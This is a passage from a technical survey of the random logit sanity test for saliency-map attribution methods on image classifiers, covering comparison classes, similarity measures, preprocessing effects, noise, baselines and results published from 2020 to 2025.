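A random class is usually unrelated to the target and absent from the picture, so faithful maps of the two logits should differ clearly. They may still be correlated, because the same prominent object may raise one logit and lower the other. Choosing the class at random is unbiased and needs no extra labels, but individual scores vary a lot.

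Another option is the least likely class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compare its map with the map for the most likely class. They expect a correlation near zero because they think a class that isn't in the image should give an uninformative map. Cai similarly expects a good method not to highlight either animal in the photograph of the cat and the dog when it explains the least likely class, a flower called the yellow lady's slipper.

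This is reasonable for maps that show only positive evidence, but less so for signed maps. The cat and the dog may be why the flower's logit is so low, in which case a faithful signed map would be negative on both animals. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations for some methods and attribute them to opposite relationships the network had learned for the two classes. A negative score can therefore be the correct result for this pair. If the user takes absolute values, the same evidence can produce a high positive score.

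The runner-up is often the class a user cares about most, for example when asking why the network chose one terrier over another. It is also the class for which a faithful method is most likely to give a similar logit map, so a high score here is little evidence against the method by itself. For probability maps, the expected score is close to −1 if the two classes share nearly all of the probability.

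If the image contains a second object that the network can recognise, the maps for the two objects' classes should highlight different places. This case is the easiest to judge by eye, and near-identical maps are probably hardest to defend here. Testing it requires images with several labelled objects, which the PASCAL VOC dataset provides. ImageNet gives each image only one label. The maps may still overlap somewhat, since a network may use one object as a clue to another, as with the child in the map for "father".

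| Comparison class | Expected similarity of faithful logit maps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | low to moderate on average | occasional related classes |
| Least likely | near 0, or negative if the map keeps signs | high if the user takes absolute values |
| Runner-up | often high | can fail a correct method |
| Another object in the image | low, with maps in different places | needs images with several labels |

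These expectations apply to networks with many classes and no large shared component. They are rough, and no theory gives an exact value that a faithful method should reach on a real network.

### Why near-identical maps still need an explanation

The hard cases rule out a fixed pass mark, but they don't justify a method that gives every class nearly the same map. Sixt and colleagues found that one group of methods had an SSIM close to 1, while all the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on the same network and images. A shared component or a pair of related classes is a property of the network and the images, so it should raise the similarity for the other methods too. It can explain why none of them scored close to 0, but not the gap between the two groups.

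For example, they explained the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph with the z+ rule and scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which is based on the absolute differences between pixels, was only 0.000371, even though a network that can tell the two animals apart does not treat them as interchangeable.

The z+ rule leaves out negative evidence, which can make the maps for different classes considerably more alike. In the classifier with three features, the "cat" and "dog" maps, (2, 2, −1) and (2, −2, 2), have a cosine similarity of −0.19. Setting the negative values to zero gives (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), and raises the similarity to 0.5. A defender of the rule could therefore argue that its maps are similar because the classes may differ mainly in their negative evidence. But it would take an unusual network for this alone to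 bring the similarity close to 1 for almost every pair of classes.

It also matters that the high scores hold for classes drawn at random, since a single pair of nearly identical maps may just come from two similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier. If the gradient maps of all the classes were multiples of a single map $u$, a small change to the image could affect the logits only by changing one number, the dot product of $u$ with the pixels. In a linear classifier this would be true of every image, and the model would have to sort images into a thousand classes using that number alone. An accurate ImageNet classifier is very unlikely to work like that.

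Comparing methods can also mislead, because noise can make two maps differ, so a noisy method may score well without being specific to the class. A fair baseline is a method whose dependence on the logit is known, such as the plain gradient, run on the same pairs of classes and processed in the same way. If the gradient also scores 0.95, the network or the choice of classes is a likely cause of the similarity. If it scores 0.5 and another method scores 0.99, the cause is more likely to be how that method builds its maps.

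## Measuring the similarity of two maps

The verdict of the random logit test depends on the similarity measure. In the four-pixel example, the map for the target class "cat" was (2, 2, 1, 0), and cosine similarity made "ship" look like an ideal result with a score of 0. Other common measures give quite different numbers for the same maps:

| Comparison class | Map | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | SSIM |
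|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| car | (0, 1, 2, 2) | 0.44 | −0.82 | −0.89 | −0.81 |
| ship | (0, −1, 2, 2) | 0 | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.69 |

By cosine similarity the "car" map is moderately similar to the "cat" map, while the other three measures make it nearly the opposite.

### Correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's own mean:

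$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)(b_j-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j-\bar b)^2}}$$

This subtraction explains the "car" row. Neither map has a negative value, so their cosine similarity can't be negative, even if they highlight very different places. Pearson correlation measures whether the pixels above average in one map are also above average in the other, and in this row they mostly aren't.

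Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean, which loses information because zero means "no contribution" in most attribution maps. The maps (3, 2, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1) have a correlation of 1, although every pixel supports the class in the first map and one pixel counts against it in the second.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values with their ranks and then applies the Pearson formula, $\rho(a,b) = r(R(a), R(b))$, where $R$ ranks the pixels and tied pixels share an average rank. It ignores how large the values are, so a map that puts nearly all its importance on one pixel can get a perfect score against a map that spreads it almost evenly, if both rank the pixels in the same order. Each unimportant pixel also counts as much as an important one, and a typical map has many more unimportant pixels, so their order can determine the score.

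None of these three measures uses the layout of the image. If someone shuffled the pixels of both maps in the same way, the scores would stay the same. Moving a highlight by two pixels can therefore reduce the measured similarity as much as moving it to the opposite corner.

### SSIM

SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both images. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it multiplies three factors:

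$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \underbrace{\frac{C_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}}_{\text{brightness}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b + C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{ab}+C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

The brightness factor compares the average values of the windows, and the contrast factor compares how much the values vary. The structure factor is the Pearson correlation within the window, apart from the constant. With the usual choice $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure factors merge into one:

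$$\text{contrast}\cdot\text{structure} = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

The constants prevent division by zero in flat windows. Their usual values are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. The table above treats all four pixels as one window and uses $L = 3$.

The SSIM of a whole image is the average over windows centred on each pixel (*DSSIM*, 2022), and it lies between −1 and 1. The window size is another setting. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, while the original implementation uses larger ones and drops a 5-pixel border from the result.

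The constants can strongly affect the score even though they are small. In *Understanding SSIM* (2020), Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared an image that brightens steadily in one direction with its mirror image, which is its exact opposite. The structure factor was −0.90 when the images were 16 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and 0.86 at 256 pixels. In the largest version, the brightness hardly changes within one window, so the constant outweighs the negative covariance. The constant also dominates wherever an attribution map is smooth or nearly empty, and such areas can raise the average towards 1 whatever the highlighted areas look like.

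Negative values cause another problem, because SSIM was designed for photographs, whose pixel values are never negative. With signed maps, the brightness and structure factors can both be negative, which makes their product positive. The maps (2, 1, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, −1, 0) have a cosine similarity and a Pearson correlation of −1, but their SSIM is 0.97 for $L = 4$.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

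Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps by their histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means the change in a map's values from one pixel to the next, not the derivative of a logit. HOG divides the map into cells, in their case 16 by 16 pixels, and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms.

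HOG correlation changes little under small shifts, because the histograms don't record where in its cell an edge lies. It also doesn't distinguish a smooth highlight from an empty area, since neither has strong edges. The usual version measures directions only from 0 to 180 degrees, so an edge from dark to bright counts the same as one from bright to dark. A map and its negative therefore have identical histograms and a score of 1, even if the maps keep their signs.

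### How preprocessing changes the score

Suppose that a method gives the map (1, 0, 0, −1) for the target and (−1, 0, 0, 1) for the comparison class. Four common ways of preparing the maps lead to four different results:

| Preprocessing | Maps | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| absolute values | (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| positive values only | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.33 |
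| rescaling to run from 0 to 1 | (1, ½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½, 1) | 0.33 | −1 |

Spearman's correlation agrees with Pearson's in every row. A user who takes absolute values would conclude that the maps do not depend on the class, while one who keeps only positive values and uses cosine similarity would find no overlap between them.

No single rule for handling signs suits every method. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took absolute values for two gradient methods whose signs they consider uninformative about importance. They kept only positive values for Grad-CAM, following its original definition, and left the signs alone for the other methods. This preserves the meaning of each map but makes methods harder to compare, because the score for unrelated maps depends on the preprocessing. For two maps of independent Gaussian noise, the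 expected cosine similarity is about 0, but it rises to $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, after taking absolute values. Pearson correlation stays near 0 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for maps without signs.

**Colour channels.** Most methods give three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which the user has to combine. For gradients, Sixt and colleagues describe summing the absolute values as the usual choice. Suppose a pixel has the values (0.5, −0.5, 0) for one class and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for another, so the classes respond to red and green in opposite ways. The absolute values sum to 1 for both classes and the signed values sum to 0 for both, so both methods hide the difference. Summing absolute values also further raises the cosine similarity of unrelated maps, to about 0.84 for independent Gaussian noise in three channels. A user can keep colour differences in the comparison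 by computing the similarity on all three channels before combining them.

**Scale.** Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to lie between −1 and 1. A drawback of dividing by the largest value is that the scale then depends on a single pixel. For example, two unrelated windows with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1, in maps that run from 0 to 1, have an expected SSIM of about $C_2/(2\sigma^2 + C_2) = 0.0009/0.0209$, or 0.04. If an extreme pixel elsewhere in each map makes its largest value ten times greater, rescaling reduces the standard deviation in these windows to 0.01 and raises their expected SSIM to 0.82.

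Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, therefore divide by the root mean square, the normalisation that Hedström and colleagues adopted. Binder and colleagues explain in their supplement that they didn't use the standard deviation because it measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning in these maps, while zero stands for no contribution. Their normalisation leaves the maps without a fixed range, so the user must still choose $L$ for SSIM and should use the same value for every method.

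Blurring removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. If two maps share a smooth pattern with variance 1 and each has its own pixel noise with variance 3, their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces the noise variance to 1/3 and hardly changes the smooth pattern, so the correlation rises to 0.75. If the maps differ only in fine detail, blurring can hide a real dependence on the class.

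Some methods have similar effects built in. A Grad-CAM map from VGG-16 has at most 196 independent values, even after software enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. The correlation between two unrelated random maps with $n$ independent values has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for 196 values and 0.004 for noise that is independent at every pixel of the enlarged map. Moderately high or low scores on single images are therefore weaker evidence when the maps come from Grad-CAM.

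Multiplying by the input kept the bird visible in the parameter randomisation test, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found the same effect in similarity scores. It can also make the maps for two different classes similar, because both contain the same image. For example, if we multiply a picture with 80% black pixels (coded as 0) and 20% white pixels (coded as 1) by two independent sets of Gaussian noise, the absolute values of the two products have a Pearson correlation of about 0.58, only because both are zero on the black pixels. If we keep the signs, the correlation is 0.

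### What a strongly negative score means

A faithful method can produce a score near −1 if the network uses the same features as evidence for one class and against the other. A method that only flips the sign of a fixed pattern can also produce such a score.

Comparing maps for three classes can show whether they share a single pattern, which comparing one pair can't. If every map is a multiple of one pattern, every cosine similarity is exactly 1 or −1. In the linear classifier with three features, the maps for "cat" and "car" have a similarity of −0.75, which might look like a partly flipped copy. But the similarity is −0.19 for "cat" and "dog" and −0.26 for "dog" and "car", so the three maps can't all be multiples of one pattern.

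In their parameter randomisation test, Sixt and colleagues also scored the inverted map and kept the higher value. This precaution treats every flipped map as a failure, which is sensible when the question is whether the pattern changes. But it would also penalise a faithful method when two classes really do use opposite evidence. Reporting both the signed score and its absolute value, over several comparison classes, avoids having to decide in advance whether a flipped map is a failure. With only two classes, similarity scores can't settle that question.

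Averaging over images can cancel positive and negative scores. A method that returns the same pattern with a random sign would score 1 on half the images and −1 on the others. Its mean score would be 0, which looks ideal, but the mean of the absolute values would be 1.

### Noise scores best

The test treats a low score as evidence that a map depends on the class, but noise also scores low. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. They consider windows at the same position in two maps, hold the means fixed and assume that the expected covariance is not negative. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that smallest value is at most

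$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

The bound holds because the covariance appears only in the numerator $2\sigma_{ab}+C_2$, which is at least $C_2$ when $\sigma_{ab} \geq 0$. The brightness factor has an absolute value of at most 1, because $2|\mu_a\mu_b|$ never exceeds $\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2$. The bound is close to 0 unless the windows are nearly flat.

A map of random noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it gets almost the best possible score even though it contains no information. A slightly negative covariance, $\sigma_{ab} = -C_2/2$, would bring the absolute score to exactly 0, but noise is already so close to 0 that the difference matters little in practice.

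Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues report the same result in their supplement for Spearman's correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps after each map is divided by its root mean square. This difference equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so the result also applies to cosine similarity.

Binder and colleagues wrote about parameter randomisation, where the two maps come from different models. They argue that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient-based methods score well, and that a similarity score can't separate this noise from the effect of randomising the model. They would use the score only to check whether randomisation changes the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also warn that tuning a method's settings to score well on such a test may select noisier explanations.

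### When both maps come from one model

The algebra does not depend on where the maps come from. A program that returned fresh random noise for every class would score about 0 on the random logit test. Real methods are less simple, because both maps come from the same network and the same image and may contain the same noise. Suppose each map consists of a pattern with variance 1 and unrelated noise with variance 3:

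| Method | Pattern in the two maps | Noise in the two maps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the class | the same | independent | 0.25 |
| depends on the class | unrelated | the same | 0.75 |

Independent noise makes the method that ignores the class look fairly class-sensitive, as we would expect from the theorem. Shared noise makes a class-sensitive method look as if it ignored the class.

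Methods that draw new random samples for each map typically have independent noise. Plain gradients involve no sampling, and most of their noise comes from the layers below the last one. The two maps, $J^{\top}w_t$ and $J^{\top}w_c$, share the matrix $J$ but not necessarily their noise, because each class combines the rows of $J$ with its own weights.

If the entries of $J$ were independent random numbers with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected correlation between the two maps would be about $\cos(w_t, w_c)$. For two unrelated ImageNet classes, this cosine is probably near 0, so the maps would look entirely different even though neither contained a meaningful pattern. For two terrier classes whose weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the correlation would be about 0.8.

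So the warning also applies to the random logit test for most randomly drawn classes, but less so for related ones. Real networks lie between pure noise and clear patterns, and the theorem alone can't show how much of a low score comes from noise.

### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues propose two changes to the parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps before the comparison. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity score with a measure of how complex each map is.

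Smooth MPRT was tested with seven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 randomised from the bottom up. Averaging over 50 noisy copies raised the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods strongly but barely changed those of the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been making the gradient methods look better. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removed explains only about a tenth of the gap. Using 300 copies instead of 50 changed the results little.

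Efficient MPRT sorts the values of a map into $B$ bins, 100 in their experiments, and computes the entropy from the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained model and $\hat e$ is the map for a fully randomised model. A higher score is better, because the map of a model that has learned nothing should look more like noise. If the shares in four bins go from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39 and the score is 0.47.

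Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a control that returned random numbers, using two ImageNet networks and two small networks trained on digits and clothing. None of the ten was consistently best. The random control ranked lower than it did under the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still beat Grad-CAM or one of the LRP rules by a small margin.

They also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its scores stay stable under minor disturbances and react to serious ones. Across 16 combinations of network and methods, Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven, and the original test in none. However, the highest reliability was only 0.74, and some differences were tiny. In one case the three tests scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

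**Adapting them to a change of class.** Smooth MPRT is easy to adapt. The user averages the maps for both classes over the same noisy inputs and then compares the averages:

$$\mathrm{sim}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, f, t),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, f, c)\Big)$$

Averaging 50 maps would reduce the noise variance in the earlier table from 3 to 0.06. The correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.94 for the method that ignores the class and fall from 0.75 to 0.06 for the one that depends on it. This assumes that the noise changes completely with each copy and that the pattern doesn't change, so the improvement on a real network will be smaller.

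With $N = 50$, one comparison needs 100 maps instead of two. Hedström and colleagues also point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the method. A user who looks at single, unsmoothed maps may learn little from a test on smoothed ones, so it makes sense to report the smoothed score alongside the ordinary one.

Efficient MPRT doesn't suit comparing maps for different classes. A randomised model has lost what it learned, but a map for another class may be just as complex as the target's map. The histogram also ignores where the values are. If the "cat" map highlights the left half of a photograph and the "dog" map highlights the right half in the same way, their entropies are equal and the score is 0, as it would be for two identical maps.

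### Thresholds and baselines

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, turn similarity scores into a pass or fail for the version of parameter randomisation that changes one layer at a time. They count a method as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM between the maps falls below 0.99. For a whole dataset, they require the mean SSIM over layers and images to be at most 0.99.

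They took the number from a table that relates SSIM to perceived quality, which they credit to the 2004 paper that introduced SSIM. Scores of 0.99 and above count as "excellent" similarity, 0.95 to 0.99 as "good", 0.88 to 0.95 as "fair", 0.5 to 0.88 as "poor" and below 0.5 as "bad". They say these labels come from people who compared low-resolution images with high-resolution ones. But someone who looks at a heatmap wants to know which part of the image it highlights, and two maps can highlight the same part with an SSIM far below 0.99.

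Sriram and Conati defend the cut-off as a minimal requirement, since a sensitive method should show at least some change. It proved very lenient. When they tested seven methods on five networks with 900 ImageNet images, all seven passed, including Guided Backpropagation.

A method can pass with very little noise in its maps. If two maps share a pattern and each has independent noise with a standard deviation $s$ times that of the pattern, their SSIM is about $1/(1+s^2)$, ignoring SSIM's constants and any difference in brightness. This falls below 0.99 once $s$ is slightly more than 0.1. Averaging over images also makes the test easier to pass. A method that returned identical maps for both classes on 95% of the images and scored 0.7 on the rest would pass with a mean of 0.985.

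A baseline is more informative than a fixed cut-off because it uses the same preprocessing and similarity measure as the score being judged. Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random Gaussian maps. The average SSIM, HOG correlation and Spearman's correlation (with and without absolute values) were all within 0.002 of zero. Two maps of uniform noise had a HOG correlation of about 0.08, which is still close to zero. A score such as 0.5 is therefore well above what random pixels produce.

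Random pixels are a weak baseline because real maps are often smooth, have large empty areas and follow the outlines in the image. An edge detector gives a stricter one. Its output doesn't depend on the class, so the similarity between the target's map and the edge map shows roughly how high a score the outlines alone can produce. If the two class maps have a similarity of 0.6, and so do the target's map and the edge map, the shared outlines may explain the whole result. For methods that multiply by the input, the image multiplied by random numbers can also serve as the baseline. For Grad-CAM, which doesn't trace edges, a better baseline is the Grad-CAM map of an unrelated photograph.

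The upper end of the scale needs a baseline too. A user can compute the target's map twice, with a different random seed or a barely visible change to the image, and compare the results. A noisy method may reach a similarity of only 0.65 even when the class stays the same. A score of 0.6 for two different classes would then mean that changing the class made almost no difference.

If $s$ is the score for two classes, $s_0$ the score against an unrelated or edge map and $s_1$ the score for the same class twice, the user can place $s$ between them:

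$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Two methods can both have $s = 0.6$ and still differ in how similar their maps are relative to $s_0$ and $s_1$. If the first method has $s_0 = 0.55$ and $s_1 = 0.95$, then $(s - s_0)/(s_1 - s_0)$ is about 0.13, and its maps of the two classes have little in common beyond the outlines. If the second has $s_0 = 0.1$ and $s_1 = 0.65$, the ratio is about 0.91, and its maps are almost as alike as the method's own noise allows. A fixed cut-off on $s$ would not distinguish the two methods.

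## Results for common attribution methods

Three studies from 2020 still provide much of the evidence on which attribution methods ignore the class. All three found that Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule each produce nearly identical maps for different classes. The studies compared different pairs of classes and used different similarity measures, so their rough ordering of the methods is more useful than their numbers. Scores from 2025 mostly fit that ordering on convolutional networks, but there is much less evidence for transformers.

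### The true class and a random class

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images and three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classify ImageNet photographs, while the third, a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, classifies the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Besides Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backprop, DeepLIFT and several LRP rules, they tested four other forms of modified backpropagation:

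- Deep Taylor Decomposition, which applies the z+ rule to layers that follow a ReLU
- PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal in the layer's input
- Deconvnet, which removes negative backward signals but ignores which ReLUs were active
- RectGrad, which in their setup kept only the top 2% of the backward signal

Almost all the modified backpropagation methods had an SSIM very close to 1. The exception was DeepLIFT, which scored between 0.4 and 0.8, as did the methods that rely on ordinary gradients. Most of the failures have been attributed to a convergence in the backward pass that makes the signals for different classes nearly parallel.

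Whether LRP passes the test depends on its propagation rule, so a score for "LRP" means little unless the author names the rule. The basic rule passes, but the z+ rule fails. Another rule weights positive contributions by α and subtracts negative ones weighted by β. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, the backward signals still became nearly parallel. With α = 5 and β = 4, they became less parallel on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier.

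The z+ rule produces nearly identical VGG-16 maps for the Persian cat and the King Charles spaniel. Their L1 difference is 0.000371, which is probably an average per pixel rather than a sum, because the colour scale of the published difference image extends to about 0.005. If so, a typical pixel differs by about 0.04% of the map's range, too little for anyone to tell by eye which animal a map was supposed to explain.

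The scores of the better group are harder to interpret. Both maps are computed from the same photograph, so some similarity is expected. The range of scores is also too wide to determine which of these methods depends most on the class.

### The most and least likely class

Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, enlarged every map to 224 by 224 pixels and computed Spearman's rank correlation. They repeated the comparison with maps from different layers of the network.

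Excitation Backprop and Guided Backpropagation had correlations close to 1 at every layer. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, a variant that also accounts for evidence against the class, came closest to 0, which was considered the ideal score. Grad-CAM, gradient times activation, and the gradient summed over channels all had negative correlations.

These negative scores depend on how a method combines the channels at each position. Suppose the backward signals in two channels are 3 and −1 for the most likely class, and −3 and 1 for the least likely class. Adding the channels gives 2 and −2, so the two maps have opposite signs at this position. Taking the largest absolute value instead gives 3 for both classes, so the maps are identical there.

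For one of their photographs, labelled "fence", the network's top prediction was a Cardigan Welsh corgi and its least likely class was the black widow spider. The corgi and spider maps were strongly negatively correlated for gradient times activation but strongly positively correlated for their own method, selective NormGrad, which measures the overall size of only the positive contributions.

They also proposed meta-saliency, a way to increase class sensitivity. It takes one small training step towards the class in question and then computes the map on the updated network. This weakened the correlation for nearly all methods. However, they expected the step to destroy the information in the least likely class's map, and that map did look more random in their examples. The lower correlations may therefore partly reflect added noise rather than a better explanation of either class.

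### Images with several objects

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, adapted this comparison to VGG-16 and the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. They again used the most and least likely classes, but computed the rank correlation on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) rather than on the pixels.

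Several methods scored higher with a step that discards negative signals than without it. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.99, while the plain gradient, which is the same method without this step, scored 0.44. RectGrad fell from 0.99 to 0.72 when it also let large negative signals through. LRP scored 0.99 with the z+ rule and 0.59 with the basic rule.

Grad-CAM's score changed the most, rising from 0.03 to 0.69 when absolute values were taken before summing the channels. Computing this altered version at earlier layers raised the score further, to 0.99 at the first block of the network. These comparisons are better evidence of a cause than a ranking of unrelated methods, because the two versions in each pair differ mainly in how they treat negative signals.

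Two published methods with a similar step scored in between. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that sets negative gradients to zero before computing the channel weights, scored 0.37. FullGrad, which adds up the absolute values of the gradients for the input and for every layer's bias terms, scored 0.48.

**The restricted pointing game.** In the ordinary pointing game, a method produces a map for each object class in the image and scores a hit if the map's highest value lies on that object. Scoring well requires both class sensitivity and accurate localisation. To separate the two, Khakzar and colleagues introduced a restricted version that uses only the map for the class with the highest output and compares it with every object in the image.

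Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle that don't overlap, and the network scores "dog" higher. A perfect method gets two hits out of two in the ordinary game but only one in the restricted game, because the "dog" map can't point at both objects. A method that always points at the dog gets one out of two in both games. A large drop from the ordinary to the restricted score therefore shows that the maps point to different objects for different classes.

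| Method | HOG correlation | Ordinary game (%) | Restricted game (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 25.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 | 12.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 7.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 6.9 |
| RectGrad, both signs | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 5.7 |
| Grad-CAM, absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 2.3 |
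| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 1.2 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 0.6 |

The two measures agree well here but disagree about Grad-CAM++ when it uses the network's fourth block instead of its last. The correlation is then only 0.23, which looks better than at the last block, but accuracy is 36.3% in the ordinary game and 37.1% in the restricted one. Khakzar and colleagues saw arbitrary highlights in such maps, which would lower the correlation without making the maps point to the right object. A method that rarely finds any object can't lose much accuracy in the restricted game, so that game is only informative for methods that localise reasonably well.

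The result for the plain gradient is less clear than its correlation of 0.44 suggests. Khakzar and colleagues remark that its maps still look insensitive to the class for many images, and that this conflicts with earlier work, including that of Rebuffi and colleagues. They leave the question open. The gradient's sign may explain part of the conflict, because one prominent object can raise some logits and lower others. Maps that show only the gradient's magnitude would then highlight the same object for many classes, even if the signed gradients differed.

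### Why the scores from 2020 are not comparable

| | Sixt and colleagues | Rebuffi and colleagues | Khakzar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 validation images | 1,000 from ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
| Networks | VGG-16, ResNet-50, small CIFAR-10 network | VGG-16 | VGG-16 |
| Classes | true and random | most and least likely | most and least likely |
| Measure | SSIM | Spearman's correlation | Spearman's correlation on HOG |
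| Guided Backpropagation | close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.99 |
| z+ rule | close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input or activation | 0.4 to 0.8 | negative | 0.59 |

The problem is clearest in the last row. The basic LRP rule, gradient times input and gradient times activation are closely related, but their scores range from below zero to 0.8.

Much of this difference probably comes from the similarity measures. HOG ignores a flipped sign, so two maps can have a high HOG correlation and a strongly negative pixel correlation.

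The results also depend on which class is compared with the target. The network may have learned strong evidence against its least likely class, while a random class may be nearly neutral or even related to the target. The least likely of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes is also a less extreme choice than the least likely of ImageNet's 1,000.

Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule had scores close to 1 in all three studies. That agreement is convincing because the studies differed in their images, class pairs and similarity measures. The ranking of the other methods is much less certain.

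### Satellite images

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) reports random logit scores for five attribution methods on three sets of satellite images. The tests used 1,024 test images from each set, with a ResNet-50 for BigEarthNet and a ResNet-18 for the other two. An image can have several labels, such as forest and agricultural land.

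Their tables need some care. They define the score as the SSIM between the maps for two classes, with lower values better, but the tables mark higher values as better and give random maps the best scores, from 0.96 to 0.98. Since independent random maps have an SSIM near 0, the published numbers are apparently one minus the SSIM. Converting them back gives these similarities:

| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
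|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| random maps | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

LIME hides random combinations of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the network's resulting scores. Like occlusion, it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

LRP again gave the most similar maps, although DeepLIFT tied with it on Five Billion Pixels. LRP's scores were not close to 1, but Klotz and colleagues did not use the z+ rule throughout. In the first third of the network they used a rule that favours positive contributions, in the middle third another rule, and in the last third the basic rule. DeepLIFT's scores fall within the range that Sixt and colleagues found for the methods that did not fail. Grad-CAM did well, as it had on PASCAL VOC.

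The setting could raise or lower these scores for reasons unrelated to the methods. Klotz and colleagues warn that two labels can depend on the same land cover, so their maps may correctly highlight the same area. LIME uses random samples, and any difference between the samples for two classes makes its maps less alike.

They also rated the reliability of the metrics themselves from 0 to 1, using the same kind of rating that Hedström and colleagues had applied to parameter randomisation. The random logit test scored 0.60, in the middle of the ten metrics. The best, a measure of how stable a map is under small changes to the image, scored 0.79, and the worst, a measure of localisation, scored 0.51.

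### Signed maps on ImageNet

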